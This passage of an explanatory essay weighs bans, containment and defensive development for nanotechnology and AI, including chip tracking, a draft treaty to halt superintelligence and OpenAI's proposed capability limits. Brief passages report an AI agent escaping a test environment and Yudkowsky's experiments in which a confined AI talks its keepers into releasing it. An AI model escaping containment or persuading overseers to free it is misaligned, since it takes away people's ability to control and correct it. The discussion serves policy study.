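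Kurzweil's "unimpeded" is also too strong, because having to work in secret makes development harder. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists and a great deal of money, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993, it used a harmless vaccine strain, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. A government's secret programme is more dangerous, since it can draw on a whole country's laboratories.

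### Fine-grained relinquishment

Kurzweil accepted some forms of relinquishment. He said that he and Joy disagreed only about its "granularity", and he wanted to give up particular dangerous products instead of whole fields. His main example was the Foresight Institute's proposed guideline that nanotechnologists should not build machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another example was a ban on machines that carry their own instructions for copying. The machines would have to get those instructions from a secure central computer.

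A ban on replicators that can function outdoors would legally be a partial ban like any other, but people would give up very little. A nanofactory would make the same goods, so a manufacturer would lose almost nothing and have little reason to cheat. Kurzweil's warning about work going underground applies much less to a technology that hardly anyone wants.

Fine-grained relinquishment does little to stop the few people who do want a dangerous technology. A terrorist looking for a machine that spreads in the wild will not accept a nanofactory as a substitute. Max More supported the approach but admitted that less cautious or less benevolent developers would refuse it. It therefore protects people mainly against accidents, which most of these writers considered the smaller danger. Kurzweil knew that it would not be enough and added regulators, defences and computer surveillance by the police,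 so his plan needs some of the policing that critics objected to in Joy's.

He also quotes, with approval, Kaczynski's view that the benefits and risks of technology are closely entangled. Kaczynski argued that nobody can discard the bad parts of technology and keep the good ones, while fine-grained relinquishment assumes that people sometimes can. That assumption looks sound for free-living replicators but is much more doubtful for AI, where the ability to find flaws in software helps attackers and defenders equally.

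### Bostrom's last resort

Bostrom agreed that bans leak, and asked what should happen when a single leak could kill everyone. He imagined the following situation:

1. A leading laboratory has just built an assembler that can make a wide range of objects.
2. It is possible to predict that dangerous replicators will be much easier to build than a defence against them. Designs for them may already be on the internet.
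3. Most of the research is public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too.

He concluded that somebody would sooner or later release a replicator and destroy the biosphere, so states would have to keep assemblers from spreading until a defence was ready. He proposed temporary limits on their use and thorough monitoring, rather than a ban. A coalition would first try to persuade countries that refused to join, then put pressure on them, and use force only if everything else failed. The force should be no greater than necessary, and the coalition might compensate the people of the country it attacked, since few of them would be to blame.

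Bostrom argued that going ahead without regulation would be an act of aggression, because it would endanger the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. If all his conditions hold, it is hard to disagree, since few people would let one government risk everyone's life out of respect for its sovereignty.

In practice nobody would know whether the conditions held. The second condition is a forecast about two technologies that do not exist yet. Intelligence about other countries is also unreliable. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction and found no stockpiles. Suppose that spies correctly identify 95 per cent of countries with a secret programme and wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the others. If one suspected country in fifty has such a programme, only 28 per cent of the accusations would be true. Bostrom's case is somewhat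 safer, because the coalition would act against a country that openly refused to sign. But a government may refuse because it distrusts the inspectors, and a government that wants to cheat can sign.

The argument is also easy to abuse. Under Bostrom's plan the coalition would keep its own assemblers, so it could end up with a monopoly on them and a reason to attack any challenger. The limits he sets depend on the attackers' own judgement of whether an attack is necessary. Drexler's doubt about a conqueror also applies, although Bostrom proposed only a temporary measure.

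Attacks can also make the danger harder to detect. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq switched to a larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 war. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who then lost track of its most highly enriched uranium. A strike on a nuclear-armed country could also start a nuclear war, which Bostrom ranked second among the sudden disasters. His last resort is therefore hardest to use against the countries most likely to build assemblers early.

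### How earlier restrictions have fared

Joy praised the Biological Weapons Convention but left out its worst failure, the Soviet Union's expansion of its germ weapons programme after signing it. The treaty had no inspectors. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the work went on inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the treaty.

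The convention partly succeeded. Most members seem to have kept their promise, and no government now claims a right to such weapons. The chemical weapons treaty, which does have inspectors, did better. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. But Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013.

The Asilomar guidelines began with scientists themselves. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to pause certain experiments that combined DNA from different species. The next February, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules, which forbade a few experiments and required stricter containment for riskier ones. In 1976 the American government made a version of the rules binding on researchers it funded, then relaxed it as the work proved safer than people had feared. Nobody is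 known to have broken the pause, which is good evidence for Joy's faith in professional conscience. But the pause was short, and the scientists who observed it were a small community that wanted to resume work. It had no effect on Soviet military biologists, who were taking up genetic engineering in the same years.

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, but there are only nine today. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Nuclear non-proliferation has worked this well because making bombs requires large plants and rare materials, and because governments that gave them up got something in return, such as an ally's protection or help with nuclear power. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, cheated, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006.

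| Restriction | Could outsiders detect a violation? | How much did members want the forbidden thing? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological weapons | Seldom | Most not much, a few a great deal | Wide compliance, one enormous violation |
| Asilomar pause | Usually, in university laboratories | Only a little, since the pause was short | Full compliance, as far as anyone knows |
| Nuclear weapons | Often | Several a great deal | Nine nuclear powers |

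More was only half right about nuclear weapons, and Bostrom was right that bans don't stop everyone. How much that matters depends on the technology. The world has so far survived with nine nuclear powers, but it might not survive if as many parties owned a replicator that can consume the biosphere.

### Drexler's invisible AI

Drexler feared that a lone programmer might make a strategic breakthrough unnoticed. That fear does not yet apply to the strongest AI models, which companies train on many thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town.

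The chips depend on very few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could therefore follow every new chip from the factory to a monitored building, or governments could stop production altogether, whereas Joy had no comparable supply chain to work with in nanotechnology.

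Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into three parts: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, keeping new chips from disappearing, and finding those that have already disappeared. They consider the last the hardest. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner, and hundreds of thousands or more have no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

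A hidden facility below that size could still do a great deal of computation. If each chip performs 10^15 useful operations a second, 1,000 chips can perform 10^24 operations in less than twelve days while drawing only about one megawatt. Training DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025, took roughly four times as many operations.

A limit on computing power also weakens with time. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that progress would continue through better data and algorithms if governments controlled only the chips. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take fewer than 10^24 in a little over four years. Drexler's lone programmer would eventually become a real problem unless governments restricted research as well as chips. But restricting research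 would bring back the difficulty that controlling chips had seemed to avoid, because inspectors would again have to look for ideas.

### The case for an international halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known recent case for a ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

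1. Engineers do not design the goals of modern AI. They train a system until it behaves well, without knowing what it has come to want.
2. What it wants will match its makers' intentions only loosely, and the difference will matter more as it gains power.
3. A superintelligence with such goals would have reasons to remove people and would be able to do it.
4. Engineers would have only one chance, because nobody could correct a machine that had already won.
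5. No company or country can prevent this by stopping alone.

Therefore all countries should stop together, until people know how to build such a machine safely.

Four of the institute's researchers turned the conclusion into a draft treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before someone else did.

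| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
| --- | --- |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Forbidden |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Free |
| Owning chips equal to more than 16 H100s | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that leads towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Restricted |

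People could keep using existing AI. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the treaty, so their case does not depend on Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. They note that governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry for risks hundreds of times less likely.

They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, expose secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian rule. They also admit that governments do not yet have the political will for it, although tens of thousands of people signed a call in late 2025 to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

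Sixteen chips draw about 16 kilowatts, less than 1/600 of the power satellites can reliably detect, so enforcement would depend on tracked sales, informers and spies. The limit does slow cheating, since sixteen chips would need about two years for 10^24 operations, on the same assumption as before. But a group that hid a thousand chips would need less than two weeks.

Another objection is that a halt would make later AI development more dangerous. Chips and ideas would keep improving in whatever areas the treaty left open, and if the treaty collapsed, AI could advance rapidly within months. Researchers would also have less chance to learn how stronger models go wrong while mistakes are still survivable. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that mistakes with weaker models teach too little about a machine that can defeat us. This is the central disagreement, and current evidence does not settle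 it. Developers do find and correct bad behaviour in today's models, but none of those models could have stopped them from doing so.

For countries that refuse the treaty, Scher and colleagues propose sanctions first and, if necessary, disrupting dangerous projects. Yudkowsky had written in *Time* in 2023 that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Bostrom's last resort was also force, but a large data centre is easier to find than an assembler. The objections that force could be used by mistake or abused still apply, as does the danger of attacking a nuclear power.

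### The limits OpenAI proposed

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed limits on superintelligence rather than a halt. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how far it surpasses them. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

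This is close to fine-grained relinquishment, since companies would give up only the most capable machines, and only for a time. But Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one broke it. Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*. That is a little harsh, since OpenAI did suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and it says it paused work on its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a test environment.

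For a yardstick, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. The loss L is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^L.

A model that always gives the right piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed the measure a few days earlier and published the company's figures. One reader quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thought it much better than counting computation alone, because it also reflects improvements in efficiency. A limit on perplexity would therefore partly prevent developers from using better algorithms to build stronger models despite a limit on chips.

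A limit on perplexity would leave another gap, because companies can make a model much more capable in later training without changing its perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared models that anyone can download and found that those with the same perplexity still improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best downloadable models overall. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that this holds for the leading companies, but if it did, the limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

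Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but he objected that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Limiting loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards models for their results. A limit could then change how companies build powerful models without delaying them much.

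Even with a better measure, outsiders would need to check the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists three main goals: locating chips, ruling out large training runs, and confirming that test results are authentic. Under a perplexity limit, an inspector would have to confirm that the model a company had tested was the one it was using.

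## Containment, defences and the order of development

Most transhumanists who wrote about replicators expected any ban to be evaded. They therefore looked for ways to build replicators that could not survive if they escaped, and for defences against replicators that somebody releases on purpose.

### Building replicators that cannot escape

A replication counter is the simplest safeguard. Each machine carries a number, and when it copies itself, the original and the copy each end up with a number one lower. Machines stop copying themselves at zero, so a machine that starts at 20 can give rise to at most 2^20 machines, or about a million. But a copying error can break the counter, and the faulty machine then keeps multiplying after the others have stopped. The caps on human chromosomes act as a similar counter by shortening as cells divide, and most cancer cells can keep dividing because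 they rebuild the caps.

The Foresight Institute's June 2000 guidelines recommend encryption to guard against copying errors. Any machine that carries its own plans should encrypt them with a cipher that turns the whole plan into nonsense if one digit is wrong, so that a mutated copy does not work at all. Many common ciphers are unsuitable because an error spoils only a small part of the message.

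The guidelines also recommend making each machine depend on a fuel or "vitamin" that does not exist in nature. In 2015 two American teams reported in *Nature* that they had tested this idea in the bacterium *E. coli*, which they redesigned to need a synthetic amino acid. One team tested about 100 billion cells without it and found no survivors. But a litre of dense culture holds about ten times as many cells, so a factory would need an even lower failure rate or a second safeguard.

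Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who works on nanotechnology, proposed keeping the plans outside the self-replicating machines. In his "broadcast architecture", described in *Self Replicating Systems and Low Cost Manufacturing* (1995), a central computer holds the plans and sends instructions step by step to many small machines. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, which Merkle wrote with Freitas, suggests sending the instructions as pressure pulses. A machine that drifts out of range receives no instructions and stops. The machines can also be smaller and simpler, and the operator can switch all of them to a new product at once.

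Merkle and Freitas compare broadcasting to a living cell, whose nucleus sends instructions to as many as ten million ribosomes. But Kurzweil (2006) thinks broadcasting will make nanotechnology safer than biology, because a cell carries all its own codes for replication. Both comparisons are correct. A ribosome cannot reproduce on its own, but a whole cell can, because it contains the nucleus. A broadcast system is therefore safe only while the central computer stays separate from the machines that copy themselves.

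Two further proposals restrict what people can build. A limited assembler makes only approved products, and neither it nor its products can copy themselves. In *Unbounding the Future* (1991), Drexler, Peterson and Gayle Pergamit suggest that regulators inspect each new design once, after which limited assemblers could make the product cheaply for everyone. They argue that people who can get almost anything they want legally would have little reason to break the rules.

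Researchers would still need unrestricted assemblers, so Drexler proposed keeping these in sealed laboratories that let out only information. The laboratories could be tiny, since a centimetre of wall around a machine a thousandth of a millimetre across is proportionally like kilometres of wall around a person. A spark of static electricity could incinerate everything inside. A researcher in Texas could safely run dangerous experiments remotely in Maine.

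But an enemy may need only information. Someone could design and test a replicator in a sealed laboratory and then publish the plans, which would be harmless only as long as nobody outside had an unrestricted assembler.

Confining an AI is harder still, because its most useful product is information. In 2002 Yudkowsky played the part of a confined AI in text conversations with two people who were sure they would not release it, and both did. He failed in two of three later attempts, so people can resist, but a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive.

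| Safeguard | Could it stop an accident? | Could it stop a determined enemy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replication counter | Yes, unless an error breaks it | No, the enemy leaves it out |
| Artificial nutrient | Yes, if nature has no substitute | No, the enemy designs a machine that eats ordinary food |
| Broadcast instructions | Yes, out of range of the signal | No, the enemy puts the plans on board |
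| Limited assembler | Yes, since it builds no replicators | Only until the enemy alters it or gets an unrestricted one |
| Sealed laboratory | Yes, while the walls hold | Only until someone outside has an unrestricted assembler |

### The Foresight guidelines

A dozen people, including Drexler, Merkle and Peterson, drafted the guidelines at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Besides the ban on replicators that can copy themselves in nature, the guidelines recommend expiry dates, records of every replication, and keeping development tools from anyone who has not agreed to the rules. Finished products would be freely available. The institute invited Joy to a discussion of the draft in May 2000. He suggested requiring developers to carry insurance, and the next version proposed cheaper insurance for developers who complied.

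The guidelines were voluntary and had almost nothing to regulate, since nobody was building replicators. The nanotechnology company Zyvex endorsed them. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, the physicist Freeman Dyson thought they might be "a bit too cautious". In 2003 the US House of Representatives passed a bill calling for a study of safeguards for self-replicating machines, including encryption and defensive technologies. But the final law required only a study of whether molecular self-assembly was feasible.

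In *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, Neil Jacobstein (2006), who revised the guidelines for several years, conceded that "a sophisticated and determined adversary" could get round most such controls. He thought that defending against such an adversary might require a monitoring and immune system.

### Why safeguards can fail together

Designers can combine several safeguards, so that a machine escapes only if all of them fail. Drexler used a bridge hung from cables to show how much redundancy can help. Suppose any one cable can hold up the bridge, each cable has a 1 in 365 chance of breaking on a given day, and workers replace broken cables overnight. A bridge with one cable lasts a year on average. With two cables, it falls only when both break on the same day, which takes 365 × 365 days on average, or 365 years. Each extra cable multiplies the expected life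 by 365.

Now add a common cause, such as an earthquake, that breaks all the cables at once and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. If the bridge would last L years without earthquakes, its expected life with them is about

1 / (1/L + 1/1,000).

| Cables | Expected life without earthquakes | Expected life with earthquakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| 2 | 365 years | 267 years |
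| 3 | 133,000 years | 993 years |
| 4 | 49 million years | 1,000 years |

The fourth cable adds more than 48 million years in one column and about seven in the other.

A shared design error has the same effect as the earthquake. If one team designs a replicator's counter, its encryption and its broadcast receiver, a single wrong assumption could disable all three. Drexler's remedy was to have separate teams solve the same problem in different ways. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of this remedy. They had 27 programmers write a program from the same specification and ran each program a million times. Most of the programs were very reliable, but different programs failed on the same inputs much more often than independent errors would explain. Separate teams help, but less than the multiplication suggests. Combining different kinds of safeguards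 works better. For example, a machine that lacks a nutrient it needs will stop even if its software is faulty.

### Active shields

None of this stops someone from building a dangerous replicator on purpose. To defend against that, Drexler proposed active shields, a term he used for "any automated or semiautomated system designed to protect without threatening", including missile defences in space. Satellites could be designed to fire only at massive flights of missiles, without being able to tell whose they were. They would then protect both sides, as a mountain range does, and no general could use them to attack. Other countries could inspect the main components to learn what the system would do, without learning how to make every part. But they would also have to check each software change, since a small one might turn the shield into a blockade.

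A shield against replicators would consist of nanomachines spread through the environment to find and destroy dangerous replicators, as white blood cells destroy bacteria. Drexler thought such a defence could win, partly because the immune system already does something similar, although no engineer designed it. He also argued that if the leading force built the shield, it could use automated engineering to invent and test attacks in advance, while its enemies would have to work in secret with fewer resources. He thought institutions could be very reliable even though people are fallible, and pointed out that no nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident.

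The immune system is encouraging evidence, but a single shield would lack the variety that helps protect a species. Immune systems differ between individuals, so a disease that defeats some usually fails against others.

Kurzweil calls the defending machines "blue goo", a kind of police force made up of nanobots. He and Freitas disagreed about whether these nanobots would have to copy themselves. Freitas proposed detecting the attackers, quickly designing a machine to destroy them, and mass-producing it in factories. Kurzweil thought this would work at first, but that a fixed defence would eventually fail against more intelligent attackers.

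Whether defenders can stop self-replicating attackers depends largely on how soon they arrive. Suppose the attackers weigh one kilogram when somebody notices them and double every 1,000 seconds. Factories make 1,000 tonnes of defenders a day, and each defender can destroy its own weight in attackers. Ignoring limits on growth from heat and food, the defenders made so far outweigh the attackers for nearly five hours. After ten hours, the factories have made about 400 tonnes of defenders, and the attackers weigh almost 70 million tonnes. If designing and delivering the defenders takes a day, only defenders already in place, or able to multiply, will be of any use.

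### The period of vulnerability

Drexler admitted that dangerous replicators would be far simpler to design than a system that could stop them all, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. He therefore expected that people would need to gain time to develop defences. Bostrom's period of vulnerability is the time between when such replicators can be built and when effective defences exist.

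Suppose that dangerous replicators become possible in 2050 and a shield against them in 2065. At a risk of 9.5 per cent a year, the figure for a thousand independent groups, the chance of disaster before the shield is ready is 78 per cent. Delaying the replicators by five years and finishing the shield five years earlier would cut that chance to 39 per cent. But a moratorium that delays both by five years only postpones the danger, because the gap is still fifteen years.

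For this reason, Freitas (2006) objects in *Molecular Manufacturing* to stopping all the research. He argues that a general ban would fail and would mainly slow the responsible groups who would have built the defences. He prefers to ban only the most dangerous machines, regulate the others according to their risk, and put defences in place before anyone needs them. *Unbounding the Future* also treats regulation mainly as a way to gain time for protective systems, which it calls by far the greatest challenge it discusses.

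The gap between a weapon and a defence against it may never close. Nuclear weapons have existed since 1945, and no country yet has a defence that could stop a large missile attack. People have relied instead on deterrence and on control of uranium and plutonium, but deterrence does not work on an escaped replicator, and a replicator needs no rare material.

### Could the shield become the danger?

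Joy thought that a shield might attack what it was supposed to protect. Kurzweil replied that the immune system does the same in autoimmune diseases, yet nobody would live long without one. The comparison supports having some defence, but it understates the risk. A 2023 British study of 22 million people's medical records found that about one person in ten had an autoimmune disease. Humanity survives these diseases because each case harms only one person, but the same failure rate would be intolerable in a shield protecting our only biosphere.

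The danger is a systematic mistake, such as classing a common kind of ocean plankton as an enemy, because every police machine would make it at once. Scattered mistakes would hardly matter. There are very roughly 10^30 bacteria on Earth, so a shield that wrongly destroyed one in a trillion would kill only about a tonne of them. Jacobstein adds that skilled attackers could reprogram an immune system to attack itself. He recommends several layers of security and continual improvement, and expects attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other. If he is right, Drexler's hope of "permanent protection" was too optimistic.

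Even a shield that worked perfectly could also be used to rule people. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a chapter of *Gaming the Future*, accepts that detecting dangerous biotechnology or nanotechnology might require surveillance down to the molecular level, even in people's homes. It argues against trusting a world government with that surveillance, because the worst people will compete harder for an office the more power it has, and a single ruler's mistake could destroy everyone.

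They propose "multipolar" shields instead. Many separate systems would watch for dangerous activity and watch one another, so that the rest could overpower any system that went wrong. Encryption would hide the sensors' recordings until they met criteria that everyone had agreed on in advance. They cite the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who compares such a sensor to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reveals only whether a bag contains explosives.

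This answers part of the objection, but the paper concedes serious gaps. The other systems could detect one of them using force, but not secretly leaking private information. Governments may also prefer systems without such limits. William Binney, an official at the US National Security Agency, built a prototype called ThinThread that kept people's data encrypted until a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections.

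The authors also have "no simple answer" to the danger that one country might deploy its shield first. Its rivals would have reason to attack before the shield was ready, since a country safe from retaliation can attack whomever it likes. They admit they greatly fear that an active shield "is itself a permanent military takeover". They want to try anyway because they think the surveillance is coming regardless, and that without an effort like theirs it will have no internal controls.

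### Differential technological development

Bostrom turned the idea of building the defence first into a general policy. He argued that because bans don't reliably stop a technology from being developed, people should concentrate on what they can affect, which is how fast each technology develops and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He defined differential technological development as trying to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and to speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies.

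In nanotechnology, he wanted defence systems in place, not just invented, before many independent powers could get the means of attack. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, drugs against bacteria and viruses, protective gear, sensors and diagnostic tests, and to delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them for as long as possible.

Joy moved closer to this view. Freitas quotes him as saying in late 2003 that these technologies would not stop themselves, and that people should do whatever they could to "give the good guys a head start".

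Some technologies are hard to place on one side or the other. Bostrom recommended pursuing information technology and surveillance vigorously, because they could make people collectively smarter and regulations easier to enforce. Yet in the same paper he listed a repressive world government among the existential risks, and surveillance would help such a government to last. Information technology has since produced the AI systems that many of these writers now fear most.

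Later authors widened the policy and made it more precise. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon proposed "differential intellectual progress", which means advancing wisdom and the understanding of risks faster than technological power. Bostrom applied his principle to AI in *Superintelligence* (2014), and Toby Ord endorsed it in *The Precipice* (2020). In *Differential Technology Development* (2022), Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues divided the technologies worth speeding up into three kinds. Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself, for example by making replicators depend on an artificial nutrient. Defensive technologies protect people from it, as a shield would. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger. On this scheme, a nanofactory is a substitute for free-living assemblers.

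### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, brought the idea to a wider audience in his essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023). He was responding partly to "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement whose supporters want technology, and AI in particular, to advance as fast as possible. He called his alternative "d/acc", in which the d can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true.

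Buterin differs from Bostrom mainly in his distrust of central power. He argued that places where defence is easy tend to be freer, and cited Switzerland, whose mountains helped self-governing communities hold out against larger states. He therefore preferred protections that people can use without a powerful authority to run them, such as air filters, to a worldwide surveillance system.

By his second essay, *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025), Buterin was less sure that building defences would be enough if superintelligence came within a few years, and he accepted that people might also need to be able to slow down the danger. He suggested making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. For example, large AI computers might run only if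 three international bodies approved them afresh every week. The approval would cover every machine or none, so the bodies could not favour particular operators. This is an ingenious protection against abuse, but it is still central control.

### Technologies that serve both attack and defence

Many protective technologies could also help an attacker. In August 2025 the American defence research agency DARPA finished a two-year competition for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, repaired 43 of them, and found 18 more that nobody had planted. Public money had sped up a protective technology, but a criminal could use the same technology to find flaws to exploit.

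Bostrom answered that a development which helps attack and defence equally is neutral, unless a responsible country makes it and so increases its lead over its enemies. This will not persuade that country's rivals, who also consider themselves responsible. Bostrom also overlooked that a technology can favour attackers at one stage of its development and defenders at another, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argued in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019).

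A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that a program has ten flaws, that an attacker finds each one with probability a, and that a defender finds and repairs each one with probability d. If they search independently, the chance that the attacker finds at least one flaw the defender has missed is

1 − (1 − a × (1 − d))^10.

| Attacker finds each flaw | Defender finds each flaw | Chance that the attacker gets in |
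| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 90% | 40% |

If both sides' tools improve equally, the program first becomes less safe and then much safer. The last two rows show the effect of a head start. A tool that raises either side's success from 50 to 90 per cent is neutral in Bostrom's sense, but the result depends greatly on which side gets it first.

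Researchers at Microsoft gave defenders such a head start in biology. In October 2025 they reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders missed many of the new versions. Before publishing, they had warned the suppliers and the software's makers and helped to develop a repair, which was the order Bostrom recommended. The repaired software caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work, but the remaining 3 per cent might be enough for a skilled attacker.

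Some protections, such as air filters against epidemics, are of almost no use to an attacker. But even a purely defensive technology can alarm a rival if only one side has it. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their defences against missiles, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Drexler's shield avoids this problem only if it protects both sides.

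### Can anyone choose the order?

A second objection is that nobody controls technology well enough to decide what comes first. The technology critic David Collingridge described the difficulty in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change its course but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, too many people depend on the technology for its course to be changed.

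The history of nanotechnology supports his view. In 2000 Freitas wanted defences against diamond-like machines that could eat the biosphere. Nobody has built such a machine, and the closest danger scientists now warn of is mirror bacteria, which nobody has made either. A defence designed to detect the machines would probably be useless against the bacteria.

But governments can change the speed of particular technologies. Freitas quotes the law professor Glenn Reynolds, who notes that Britain banned private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and that Germany later fired missiles at Britain rather than the reverse. Reynolds meant this as a warning against bans, but it also shows governments affecting who gets a technology first, since the German army paid for the rockets. In 2020 the American government sped up several vaccines by paying to manufacture them before the trials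 had finished.

In 2025 the United States slowed both dangerous research and work on defences. In May President Trump ordered a pause in federally funded research that can make pathogens more dangerous, which is the sort of delay Bostrom wanted. In August the health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million. It said that these vaccines did not protect well enough against upper airway infections and that it would support other methods. But mRNA vaccines are among the fastest to design, so the decision slowed one of the defences on Bostrom's list.

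These decisions suggest that the hard part is getting governments to agree on a direction and keep to it. A defence may take decades to build, and an election can end its funding before it is finished. Private investors are unlikely to replace that funding while the danger is still hypothetical.

People who cannot predict the next danger can still favour defences that work against many dangers. Cleaner indoor air would reduce the spread of ordinary influenza as well as an engineered virus, so the money would not be wasted if the engineered virus never came. Governments could justify paying for it without settling any argument about extinction. No defence of this kind is yet available against a superintelligence with the wrong goal.

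## Accelerated development as a protection

Some transhumanists thought that people would be safer if they developed the dangerous technologies faster. They gave three reasons, often together, though each could be true without the others. Open societies might have to stay ahead of reckless developers. Superintelligence might protect people from nanotechnology if it came first. People also die every day of diseases that the new technologies could cure.

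### Staying ahead of reckless developers

Max More made the case about reckless developers in his reply to Joy for the Extropy Institute. Put in order, it runs as follows:

1. Reckless developers will refuse the safeguards that careful ones accept.
2. Dangerous machines will therefore appear whatever the careful developers decide.
3. Only people with the most advanced knowledge can defend themselves against such machines.

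Therefore open societies must speed up their own work. The press release *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy* (More, 2000) said more bluntly that holding back would "shift power into dangerous hands".

Knowledge protects people only if somebody uses it to build a defence. More recognised this and called for better defences against nanotechnology, faster work on disabling engineered pathogens, and more thought about how to limit a runaway AI. These proposals are close to Bostrom's differential technological development. But More also wanted to accelerate the dangerous technologies themselves. His argument for this is weaker, because a country can develop them faster without increasing its lead over others.

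Suppose open societies would build the first assembler in 2050 and a hostile state would copy it two years later. If the open societies hurry and build it in 2040, the hostile state copies it in 2042. Their lead is still two years, and everyone has had ten years less to prepare. AI has roughly followed this pattern so far. American companies have improved their models greatly since 2022, and Chinese models are still only months behind. More's argument works better against a rival who doesn't need to copy. If the hostile state would build an assembler by itself in 2045, open societies that expect to build one in 2050 have a reason to hurry.

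### The proactionary principle

In 2004, after an Extropy Institute conference, More turned his objections to Joy into a general rule, the proactionary principle. He wrote it as a rival to the precautionary principle. In a well-known 1998 version of the precautionary principle, scientists and activists meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin declared that when an activity threatens health or the environment, people should take precautions even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. They wanted whoever proposes the activity to bear the burden of proof.

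More complained that this rule counts the harm a technology might do and ignores the harm people suffer without it.

| Question | Precautionary principle (1998 version) | Proactionary principle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has to make the case? | Whoever wants to go ahead | Whoever wants a restriction |
| What counts as a cost? | Mainly the harm the technology may do | That harm, and also the benefits lost through a restriction |
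| How much does an unproven danger matter? | It can justify action | It ranks below proven dangers |
| How do natural risks compare? | The rule concerns human activities | They count the same as technological ones |

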